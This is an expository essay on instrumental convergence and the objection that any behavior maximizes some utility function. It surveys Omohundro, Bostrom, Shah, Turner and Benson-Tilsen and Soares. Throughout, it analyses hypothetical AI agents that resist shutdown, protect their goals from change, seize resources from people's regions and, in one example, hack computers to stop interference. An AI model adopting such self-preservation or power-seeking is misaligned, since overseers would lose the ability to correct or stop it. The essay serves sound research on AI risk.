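# Instrumental convergence and the objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function

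## The risk argument and the objection that any behavior maximizes some utility

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only as a means. The thesis matters to the debate about AI risk because it implies that an AI system could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a harmful goal.

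Writers on AI risk often combine the instrumental convergence thesis with an idea from decision theory. They argue first that a sufficiently capable agent will behave like a maximizer of the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and second that utility maximizers gather power and resist shutdown. The vacuity objection is that the first step does not support the second. Every possible behavior maximizes some utility function, so calling an agent a utility maximizer rules out no behavior and gives no reason to expect that the agent will resist shutdown.

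### Why different goals could lead to the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have a number of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The usual example is a machine whose goal is to play good chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that such a machine should try to keep its power on, because it can't play chess without power. This argument doesn't assume that the machine feels fear or has an evolved instinct to survive. By the same reasoning, the machine should try to get more resources if they would help it play better, and should resist a change of goal because it would then play less chess. Omohundro extends the argument to making copies of itself and improving its own algorithms, and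 holds that almost any simple goal could replace chess. Omohundro calls the exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, "perverse" goals and considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

An earlier piece, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the chess robot an explicit utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The argument depends a good deal on this choice of function. Utility comes from games won, not from the motor commands the robot issues along the way, so the robot can spend an hour guarding its plug and lose only that time.

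In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the general thesis that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chance of an agent achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one example. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios its future actions could make the goal more likely to be achieved. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason to survive, even if its designers gave it no final concern for its own survival. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Few people have a drive to fill out a tax return, but most do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

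Bostrom presents the instrumental convergence thesis as a way to predict an agent's behavior. The same paper defends the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so even a very intelligent agent might only want to count grains of sand or calculate digits of pi. If so, an observer who knows that an agent is very intelligent still knows little about what it wants. Convergent instrumental reasons would let the observer predict some of the agent's behavior even while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals. Bostrom allows for exceptions here too. An agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from alteration, but it might change them deliberately to become a partner that others can trust.

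### From coherence to utility maximization

So far the argument has assumed an agent with a goal. Decision theory comes in when writers try to establish that advanced AI will have goals, or will at least act as though it did. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay whose title rejects the opening premise, gives a quick version of the usual reasoning:

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
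2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one will be able to represent such agents as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a cent for each swap to a preferred item, can trade around the circle and end up with the original item and three cents less. According to the essay, authors typically go on from step 3 to suggest that expected-utility maximizers will look goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down.

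The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed that last step in 2018. Shah focused mainly on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best-known result of this family. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one outcome and a 50% chance of another. If an agent's choices satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always chooses the lottery with the higher expected utility.

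Shah reads the theorem as a result about how to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a full description of an agent's choices would have to list its pick from each pair. If its preferences never run in circles, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, and the theorem shows that ten numbers still suffice to describe the choices among all of them. But it does not specify what those numbers are. In a world without chance, which the agent could predict perfectly, the theorem would require almost nothing except that preferences not run in circles. An argument for AI risk ought to work in such a world too, and Shah finds it hard to believe that this requirement alone could imply that an AI would take over the world.

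### A utility function for every policy

Shah's central argument is a construction. It needs the notion of a policy, a rule that says what an agent does in every situation it could meet. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define the situation as the agent's history, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received so far. This is the action-observation history. Take any policy at all, and for every history h and action a define

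U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, the maximum possible, while an agent that departs from it collects 0 at the step where it departs. So the policy maximizes U. The construction assumes nothing about the policy, so every policy maximizes a utility function built from it in this way.

Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It does not plan, and it ignores what happens around it. It still maximizes expected utility, because there is a utility function U that assigns 1 to each twitch. If someone unplugs the robot, it does not resist, and its utility under U does not fall. A second robot fights off anyone who comes near its plug, and it maximizes a different utility function, which assigns 1 to each of its blows. Someone who knew only that each robot maximized some utility function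 could not predict which one would fight.

A robot that tries to maximize its total twitching over a long future has reason to protect itself, because a broken robot cannot twitch. A highly capable one might well want spare parts and a secure power supply. But other utility functions fit the same twitching. For example, a twitch could be worth 1 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/9 at the third, and so on. All the twitches after the first are then worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... = 1/2. At every step, the present twitch is worth more than all possible later ones combined, so the robot never gives one up to make itself safer. An observer who watched the robot twitch for a year could not tell which function it was maximizing, even though a robot maximizing total twitching might pause to fix its power supply if it could, and one maximizing the second function would not.

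In a comment on the argument, one of Leike's co-authors pointed out a gap in Shah's original construction. Suppose a policy does ordinary work for two steps, switches itself off at the third, and calls for ordinary work in every other situation. Following it earns 3. An agent that refuses to switch off earns 2 for the first two steps and 0 for the refusal, but it can then do ordinary work for ten more steps at 1 each, for a total of 12. The function meant to fit the self-terminating policy would therefore reward an agent for surviving. Keeping utility at zero from the first deviation onward fixes this, because refusing then earns only 2. Shah accepted the correction and explained that the original version assumed an agent that runs forever, in which case either version works.

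The result also holds in the standard mathematical setting for this subject, the Markov decision process (MDP). This is a model with states, actions and transitions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function, which scores states or steps, usually represents the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any MDP without a reward function, and any policy, one can add a reward function that makes the policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere would do this trivially, by making all policies equally good, but the proof also shows that the reward function can rule out most other policies. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random, it can be made the only optimal policy. If it sometimes chooses at random, the only other optimal policies are those that use only actions it sometimes takes.

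Shortly before Shah, Leike and colleagues had used the same construction to give a reassuring result, that a reward function for a well-behaved agent exists. Let H be the set of histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies stay inside H, such as one that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. They acknowledged that this settles little in practice. A learned reward model might be unable to represent that function, might need too much data to learn it, or might generalize wrongly, and the trained agent might still not behave as the function requires. The existence of a suitable function is equally weak evidence of danger, because we can know that some utility function fits a helpful system and another fits a murderous one without examining either system.

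### What the objection supports

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, states Shah's argument in two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximize some utility function without being goal-directed. The reply accepts that this is technically sound but argues that Shah overlooked a connection between coherence and goals. Shah left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), which also argues against Shah, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

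The objection could mean at least three things: that coherence alone does not imply danger, that instrumental convergence is false, or that the risk from AI is low. Shah defends only the first.

Shah seems to be right about that claim, though one could object that a twitching robot is not intelligent and that the worry was always about intelligent systems. Shah answers that an agent could in principle predict the world very accurately and know how to steer it without any of that knowledge affecting what it did. He readily agrees that no one would build such an agent, but that is a fact about builders, and an argument that relies on it is no longer an argument from coherence.

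Instrumental convergence survives the objection as a conditional claim about agents with goals. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts with an agent whose final goal concerns the future, and Omohundro likewise starts with goal-seeking systems. The twitching robot does not meet that condition, so its indifference to being unplugged is not a counterexample. The objection is a bigger problem for the claim that convergence holds across "a wide range of final goals". If every function on histories counts as a possible goal, then so do the functions that reward twitching and self-termination. The claim then depends on what share of all possible goals these functions make up, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gives a way to measure that.

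Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed agents. Shah also expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a written-down function must be fairly simple. A full case for catastrophe, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's, needs further premises about what people build and deploy.

Some defenders of the coherence arguments reply that Shah refuted a claim they never made. They say the theorems describe how an agent that already has goals must behave, and that the goals come from elsewhere, such as training that selects for outcomes. Others point out that the theorems do have testable implications once one specifies what counts as a resource and assumes that the agent does not care how it spends it. For example, a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and one can check whether it wastes any.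 Shah has accepted this point about particular systems. The remaining disagreement is about an argument that assumes only that a system is intelligent. Such an argument needs a further assumption before it predicts anything about survival or resources. This could be a limit on what utility can depend on, a claim about which goals are common, or a description of how developers select their systems. The assumption must be strong enough to support the prediction and true of the systems that training actually produces.

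## How the result depends on what the utility function ranges over

Shah's twitching robot maximizes a utility function that assigns utility to the twitches. If utility could depend only on what the robot later saw through a camera, a twitch would add no utility unless it changed the picture. The AI researcher Alex Turner found that agents that plan perfectly have no general tendency to stay alive if their utility can depend on their actions as well as their observations, a very strong tendency if it depends on observations alone, and a moderate one if it depends on the state of the world.

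### A small example

Suppose an agent has three turns. On the first it chooses "live" or "die", and on each of the other two it presses 0 or 1. If it chose to live, a screen shows each digit as the agent presses it. If it chose to die, it can still press the buttons, but the screen stays blank.

The agent can press 00, 01, 10 or 11 after either "live" or "die", so each choice leads to four possible action-observation histories. Observation histories leave out the actions. Living still leads to four of these, but dying leads to only one, in which the screen stays blank. If utility depends only on the final state, meaning what the screen shows at the end, living leads to two possible outcomes and dying to one.

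If each outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, every outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility. The probability that the best outcome is reached through "live" therefore equals the share of outcomes reached that way.

| Utility depends on | Outcomes after "live" | Outcomes after "die" | Chance that the best outcome requires living |
|---|---|---|---|
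| Action-observation history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Observation history | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Final state | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

Turner explains the tie for action-observation histories with a swapping argument. For any utility function, we can swap the value of each history that begins with "die" with the value of the history that begins with "live" and continues with the same presses. If the original function gives its highest value, say 0.9, to dying and then pressing 0 and 1, the new function gives 0.9 to living and then pressing 0 and 1, so an agent that maximizes the new function lives. A second swap restores the original function, so the functions that favor dying pair off one to one with the functions that favor living, and neither group is larger.

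Observation histories can't be paired this way, because there are four in which the agent lives and only one blank one. But the blank history's value can be swapped with that of any one of the four, so each utility function that favors dying yields four different functions that favor living, which gives the 4/5.

Shah's premise remains true when we restrict what utility depends on. For example, dying maximizes the utility function on observation histories that assigns 1 to the blank screen and 0 to everything else. But the restriction makes such functions a minority. It also rules out some preferences. No function on observation histories can favor pressing 01 after death over pressing 10, since both leave the screen blank. The vacuity objection has its full force only when utility can depend on the agent's actions, because then as many functions favor dying as favor living.

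### Turner's pixel-flipping environment

Turner's own example is larger. In a deterministic environment, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and plans over 50 steps, flipping one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning that none of its later actions affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it stays in control of the image.

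If the image measures 100 by 100 pixels, an agent that flips the second pixel has 10,000 options at each of the 49 remaining steps, so it can bring about 10,000^49 = 10^196 observation histories. An agent that flips the first pixel can bring about only one. Turner's result does not require a probability distribution. It uses the orbit of a utility function, which is the set of all versions of the function made by swapping which history gets which value. For any utility function on observation histories, flipping the second pixel is at least as good as flipping the first under at least 10^196 out of every 10^196 + 1 versions in its orbit.

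The same counting applies when the agent loses only part of its control. If flipping the first pixel left the agent able to flip only two of the pixels afterward, it could still produce 2^49 observation histories, or about 560 trillion. That is negligible next to 10^196, so nearly all versions of the utility function would still favor the second pixel.

Once the histories include actions, the advantage disappears. A dead agent can still try to flip any of the 10,000 pixels at every step, so there are 10^196 action-observation histories on each side, and the swapping argument matches them one to one. Turner concludes that a perfect planner with a random utility function of this kind would appear to twitch at random. The argument covers deterministic environments. Turner expects that adding randomness would not produce any interesting convergence, but says the details would matter.

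For goals that depend on states, Turner shrinks the image to two by two pixels and treats the environment as a Markov decision process. The agent stays forever in the state it reaches at the last step and maximizes its average reward per step, so only that final state counts. Turner allows a living agent 16 possible final images and a dead agent one, and infers that at least 16/17 of the versions of any reward function favor staying alive. This looks slightly too high. Because the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, its starting image determines whether the final image has an even or odd number of black pixels. That leaves eight possible images and a share of 8/9. The corresponding ratios, 16 to 1 and 8 to 1, are both far below the ratio for observation histories in the same environment, which is 4^49 to 1, or about 3 × 10^29 to 1.

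Turner calls the state-based tendency "moderate", but its strength depends on the size of the world. With the 100-by-100 image, a living agent could finish on roughly 10^133 images, so almost every state-based goal would favor survival there too. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proves that certain symmetries in a Markov decision process are enough to make most reward functions favor keeping options open.

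A reader of Turner's argument pointed out a parallel in computer chess. Programmers had a chess engine assign random values to positions and play against itself at different search depths. The versions that searched deeper consistently won, even though the values were meaningless. They seemed to choose moves that gave them more legal moves later, because the highest of many random values is more likely to lie in a branch with many positions. The engine resembles an agent whose goals concern states, since the random values belonged to positions rather than moves.

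### When coherence is evidence

The coherence theorems begin with preferences, so Turner also had to show that the counting works for preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has four axioms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the first, completeness, requires that for any options A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B or B at least as good as A. The second, transitivity, requires that if B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity says that if the agent ranks B strictly between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.

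Turner's proof relabels the outcomes. Let φ be a relabeling, such as one that exchanges apples and pears, and define a new preference ordering by the rule that the agent prefers lottery M to lottery L in the new ordering exactly when it prefers φ(M) to φ(L) in the old one. An agent that liked apples best becomes one that likes pears best. Suppose the old ordering satisfies the axioms. The theorem then supplies a utility function u, and the agent prefers φ(M) to φ(L) exactly when u has the higher expected value under φ(M). But the expected value of u under the relabeled lottery equals the expected value of u(φ(o)) under the original lottery, where o stands for an outcome. So the new ordering also maximizes the expected value of a utility function, namely

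u′(o) = u(φ(o)),

and therefore it satisfies the axioms as well.

Each coherent ordering thus corresponds to a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit, which do not affect which option is best. Relabelings of the ordering match relabelings of the function, so the same share must favor staying alive in both cases.

Knowing that an agent is coherent can therefore help predict its behavior, depending on what its preferences are about. If the agent with the screen picked its first action by tossing a coin, it would live with probability 1/2. If it instead has coherent preferences over observation histories, an observer who treats all relabelings of those preferences as equally likely would expect it to live with probability 4/5. If the preferences are over action-observation histories, the probability is still 1/2, so knowing that the agent is coherent doesn't help the observer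 predict whether it will live.

Shah accepts that coherence over states can have consequences, but does not think this repairs the original argument, which doesn't specify what an AI's preferences range over. Turner thinks the choice of domain is not an extra assumption, because anyone who makes a coherence argument has already specified what the agent is coherent over. Shah thought their remaining disagreement was mostly about the word "assumption". I see no disagreement between them about the mathematics, and Shah is right that the specification needs its own defense, since it can change the answer from 1/2 to 4/5.

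### Whether a coherence theorem can choose the domain

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo looks for such a defense in the coherence theorems and doesn't find one, because no coherence theorem requires utility to depend on world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at an instant. Preferences can instead be over world-trajectories, which are ways the whole universe could play out from beginning to end. Ngo's example is a traveler who pays $50 for each leg of a round trip from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley. The trip looks incoherent if the traveler's preferences are about which city to be in, because staying put was free, but a traveler with preferences over trajectories may simply like going around in a circle.

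Requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at one time would also exclude goals that people have. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any single year may not contain enough information to tell whether the author succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. People who follow moral rules also care about what they do along the way, and the same could be true of an AI. Turner discusses a utility function that equals zero if the agent has ever disabled its off-switch, and otherwise equals the value of the final state. This function depends on the agent's past actions and removes the incentive to disable the switch. Turner found it hacky because it rules out the bad action directly, and noted that the agent might still manipulate people.

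Even restricting the utility function to world-states may not make coherence testable. A traveler who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so the final state differs from the first. Similarly, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later has chosen between different pairs of states, because only the second pair includes a memory of refusing. We would ordinarily call this person inconsistent, but only because we ignore such small differences, which the axioms do not require an agent to do. Ngo concludes that the states would have to be coarse categories based on features that humans consider important, and that the standard coherence arguments would then no longer apply. Shah also doubts that using world-states can make the argument work unless they are very coarse. Ngo has since lost confidence in the two definitions, though not in the broad argument.

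Philosophers call this problem the reindividuation of outcomes. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines attempts to save requirements such as transitivity from counterexamples by describing the outcomes in finer detail. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that this strategy can make the requirements vacuous. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant to the agent, and so provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate. If that is right, we can't use decision theory to determine which row of the table applies to an AI system.

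### Putting actions back into the observations

The restriction to observations is also easy to undo. Turner notes that one can turn any utility function on action-observation histories into one on observation histories by including the agent's previous action in its next observation. In the small example, suppose a second display shows the last button the agent pressed, whether or not the agent is alive. The agent can affect nothing new except this display, but dying now leads to four observation histories instead of one, so the chance that the best outcome requires living falls from 4/5 to 1/2.

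Something similar happens in a deterministic and reversible world, where the present state determines the past. If different actions always have different effects, each sequence of actions leads to a different state. An agent that observed the full state could then, in principle, work out everything it had done, and its observations would distinguish as many histories after death as before it. The laws of physics do appear to be reversible, but Ngo argues that our expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. Real agents also observe very little of the world. Turner points out that reversibility alone does not remove convergence if the agent can't see the full state, because a dead agent's button presses might disturb some air molecules but the main screen would stay blank.

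The tie also depends on letting a dead agent continue to act, which is a normal convention in these models even though a destroyed robot cannot act. If death ended the agent's actions, there would be one action-observation history after "die" and four after "live", and living would be optimal with probability 4/5 under random utilities. The convention better fits an agent that keeps running after someone has cut it off from the world, for example by locking its robot body in a box.

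### The dispute over how to model the states

If the result depends on how the world is described, perhaps a modeler can get any result by choosing the description. Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* responds to two versions of this objection. In the first, a student keeps a blog of every action, which nobody reads, and the modeler includes the blog in the state. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, and all states have equal POWER, Turner's measure of how much an agent could achieve from a state on average across many goals. In the second, an agent can reach three final states by going right and one by going down. A critic could suppose that the one is really a million states that look alike to us, in which case most reward functions would favor going down.

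Turner used to accept this reasoning and now rejects it. The engineers who build an agent decide what it receives as input and what it can output. Those choices, together with how the environment behaves, determine the states, actions and transitions. In the video game Pac-Man, running into the red ghost at the wrong moment leads to a game-over screen. Saying that this screen is five googolplex different states makes a false claim about the agent's input. Turner accepts that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost.

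One commenter answered that the subjectivity had just moved to the choice of encodings. If a designer gave Pac-Man only three states (the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after), avoiding the ghost would no longer keep more options open. Turner replied that he aims to predict the behavior of agents as people actually build them, and that their encodings are an empirical matter even if several designs are possible. This is a good answer to the charge that a modeler can choose any result, but it is less helpful for predicting what a trained agent will want. The encodings limit which differences the agent can detect but do not determine which ones it cares about. In 2023 Turner added a warning to the pixel-flipping argument, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because reward functions are not goals.

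Another critic proposed a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written, including messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the window. The state therefore includes the chatbot's actions, and Turner agreed that optimal policies in this model have no common tendency. The critic next placed the chatbot in a detailed model of the Earth, where its messages would appear whatever else happened. A chatbot that maximized the customer's payments might still do best by hacking most of the world's computers and preventing anyone from interfering. Turner answered that this describes one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. Nothing in that model could stop the chatbot from writing more text, so it had no options to protect.

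The critic found it absurd that adding a log of the agent's actions to an environment could make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner replied that the log changes which goals we are counting. If the final state in the small example includes a full log of button presses, there are four final states after "live" and four after "die", so independent random utilities favor living with probability 1/2. But goals that depend only on the main screen still favor living with probability 2/3. Turner argues that the goals we might want to give an agent are structured somewhat like these, rather than being random preferences over everything it has done, so we should still expect convergence in practice.

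The critic preferred to get the same result by giving more weight to simpler goals. Turner was not sure this would work, because many simple goals also refer to past actions. In the small example, "always press 0" is no more complicated than "finish with a 0 on the screen", but only the goal about the screen gives the agent a reason to stay alive.

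## The theorem that most reward functions favor keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence informally. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned part of the argument into a theorem about agents that care only about how the world ends up. Turner and colleagues later used a different model to count how many goals favor survival, which the earlier theorem does not do.

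### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model

The 2016 model divides the universe into regions, such as the part where people live and the parts where they don't. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its resources, such as energy, matter or technology, determine which actions it can take. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region. Its utility therefore can't depend on how it acted along the way or on how regions relate to each other, such as whether two of them match.

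An agent that doesn't care at all what happens in the region where people live might still go there for resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it relies on some resources, loses none of them permanently and yields new ones. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later generate at least that much. If the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The short proof is that an agent that takes nothing from the region can do no better than the best outcome possible without the region's resources, and by assumption some other strategy beats that outcome. The result also covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose from any change to the region.

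In a toy version, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If the people's region has 100 bits and the other regions contain at least 100 zeros, an agent indifferent to the people's region burns at least 99 of those 100 bits. An agent that wants 1s there also changes the region, leaving at most one bit as a 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent with no concern for people would ignore them only if exploiting their region would use more resources than it yielded, and would trade with them only as long as it gained more from trade than from force. They find the first condition implausible, since each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

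The model relies on strong assumptions, several of which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. The agent knows exactly what its actions will do and always finds the best strategy. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can't easily represent its death. The main limitation for the vacuity objection is that the theorem covers any utility function that meets its conditions but doesn't establish how many do. A utility function that assigns every final state the same value does not meet them, because no resource could improve the outcome.

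### The options available from a state

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the state. The agent discounts future rewards with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value.

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway. It can switch itself off permanently, or it can enter the kitchen, and the hallway door will lock behind it. From the kitchen it can go to the garage and back any number of times, and it can stay in either room forever.

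Each policy has a discounted state-visit distribution, which lists how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. If γ = 0.9, the robot's successive steps count for 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. Three of its plans divide that total among the states as follows.

| Plan | Hallway | Off | Kitchen | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
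| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Go through to the garage and stay | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

We find a plan's value by multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and adding the results. If the reward is 5 for being off, 10 for the garage and 0 for the other states, then switching off has a value of 45 and going to the garage has a value of 81. Alternating between the two rooms is never the robot's single best plan, because staying in whichever room has the higher reward is at least as good. Turner and colleagues call such plans dominated, and their proofs can ignore them.

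One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every distribution in the second set into a distribution in the first. Swapping "off" and "kitchen" turns the first row of the table into the second, so the options after entering the kitchen contain a copy of the options after switching off. The reverse is false, because the robot has only one possible future once it is off.

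In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of a shopping trip. Before you go, you can ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of your life. After the insult, you can still walk to any of the shops. If the friend still likes you, you have a counterpart to each of those walks and can also go by car.

The copy must be exact, even in its timing. If the robot had to spend one step in a stairwell before reaching the kitchen, no plan that kept it switched on could give any one room more than 8.1 units of time. No relabeling could then match the 9 units it spends switched off. Turner called this "a pretty delicate graphical requirement".

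### How POWER measures a state

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let R be a reward function drawn from some distribution, and let V*(s, γ) be the total discounted reward the agent would collect if it started in state s and acted optimally for R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E stands for the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The weights on all later steps add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula divides by that sum. POWER is thus on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

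Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A robot that is off collects the same reward at every later step, so its POWER is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. A robot in the kitchen can spend every later step in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the higher of two random numbers. The chance that both numbers are below x is x², so the average of the higher one is the integral of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Neither figure depends on γ.

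Other distributions give different results. If the robot is certain to get a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, being off has a POWER of 1 and the kitchen has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues needed a way to generalize across distributions to claim that shutdown generally leaves an agent with less power.

### What "most" means

They used orbits, formed here by swapping which state gets which reward. For example, the rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned in six ways to the three states in which the robot can stay.

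| Off | Kitchen | Garage | Best plan for a patient robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay in the kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay in the kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go to the garage |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go to the garage |

Four of the six favor staying alive. The hallway has a reward too, so a reward function with four distinct values has 24 versions. The share that favors staying alive is still two-thirds, because the robot collects the hallway's reward exactly once whatever it chooses.

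The robot has to be patient because of the fifth row, where it earns nothing during the step it must spend in the kitchen on its way to the garage. If γ is below 1/2, it does better in that row to switch off at once and collect 5 forever, so three versions favor each choice.

Formally, a statement such as "the kitchen has at least as much POWER as being off" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favor the kitchen as favor being off. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the versions that the kitchen must win or tie. They apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions, with a single known reward function as a special case.

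"Most" can therefore mean exactly half, as it does for the impatient robot. Every version also counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that reward function, so "most" doesn't mean most training runs. A developer who wants the robot to switch itself off after work might be 90% likely to choose one of the first two rows, but four of the six rows would still favor staying alive. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

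### The two main results

The first result is that if the options from state s contain a copy of the undominated options from state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate.

To see why, suppose some distribution gives s′ more POWER than s, and the rewards are then swapped using the relabeling that produced the copy. The agent can now earn at least as much from s as it could from s′ before the swap, and at most as much from s′ as it could from s before the swap. So s now has more POWER than s′. In the first row of the table, for example, being off has a POWER of 10 and the kitchen has a POWER of 5. Swapping the rewards for those two states gives the third row, where these values are reversed. The swap never turns two different versions into the same one, so the versions that favor s′ can't outnumber those that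 favor s.

The second result concerns actions. Suppose that in state s the agent can take action a or action b, and that the options after a contain a copy of the options after b. Then, for most reward functions and at every discount rate:

- a leads to at least as much POWER as b, provided that the agent can't return to s after taking b.
- a is at least as likely to be optimal as b, provided that no other kind of action in s would let the agent reach the states that a and b lead to.

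The robot in the hallway meets both conditions. It can't return to the hallway once it is off, and it has no third way out.

If all the states' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping states leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so the inequality must hold for it. We can calculate the strength of the tendency when each reward is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. On the scale that POWER uses, switching off is worth R(off). Entering the kitchen is worth R(kitchen), plus γ times any amount by which R(garage) exceeds R(kitchen). That excess averages 1/6, counting it as zero when the garage's reward is lower, so entering the kitchen is worth 1/2 + γ/6 on average. Because R(off) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability that entering the kitchen is the better choice is also 1/2 + γ/6. This probability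 rises from 1/2 when the robot considers only its next step (γ = 0) toward 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner's example on AXRP is a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend a turn upgrading the teleporter to reach that spot too. The upgrade increases the person's power but wastes time for almost every destination. In a small environment of this kind, Turner and colleagues calculate that a detour leads to a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the direct route, but has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal. The link between power and optimal behavior therefore depends on the shape of the environment and isn't true by definition. It is most reliable at a fork where the agent must give up one set of outcomes to get the other.

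### Shutdown when only the long run counts

Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also studied agents that maximize their average reward per step over an infinite future. That average depends only on the state where the agent ends up or the cycle of states it repeats forever, so the stairwell no longer matters.

The theorem for this case compares two sets of long-run outcomes. If the first set contains a copy of the second, and neither shares any states with the remaining undominated outcomes, then for most reward functions, optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the first set as in the second. A corollary is that, for any particular state in which the agent could stay forever, optimal policies tend not to end up there if the agent can reach at least one other such state.

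This matters little for a spot in the middle of a room, because the robot can still cross it any number of times. But an agent can never leave a shutdown state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments of this kind.

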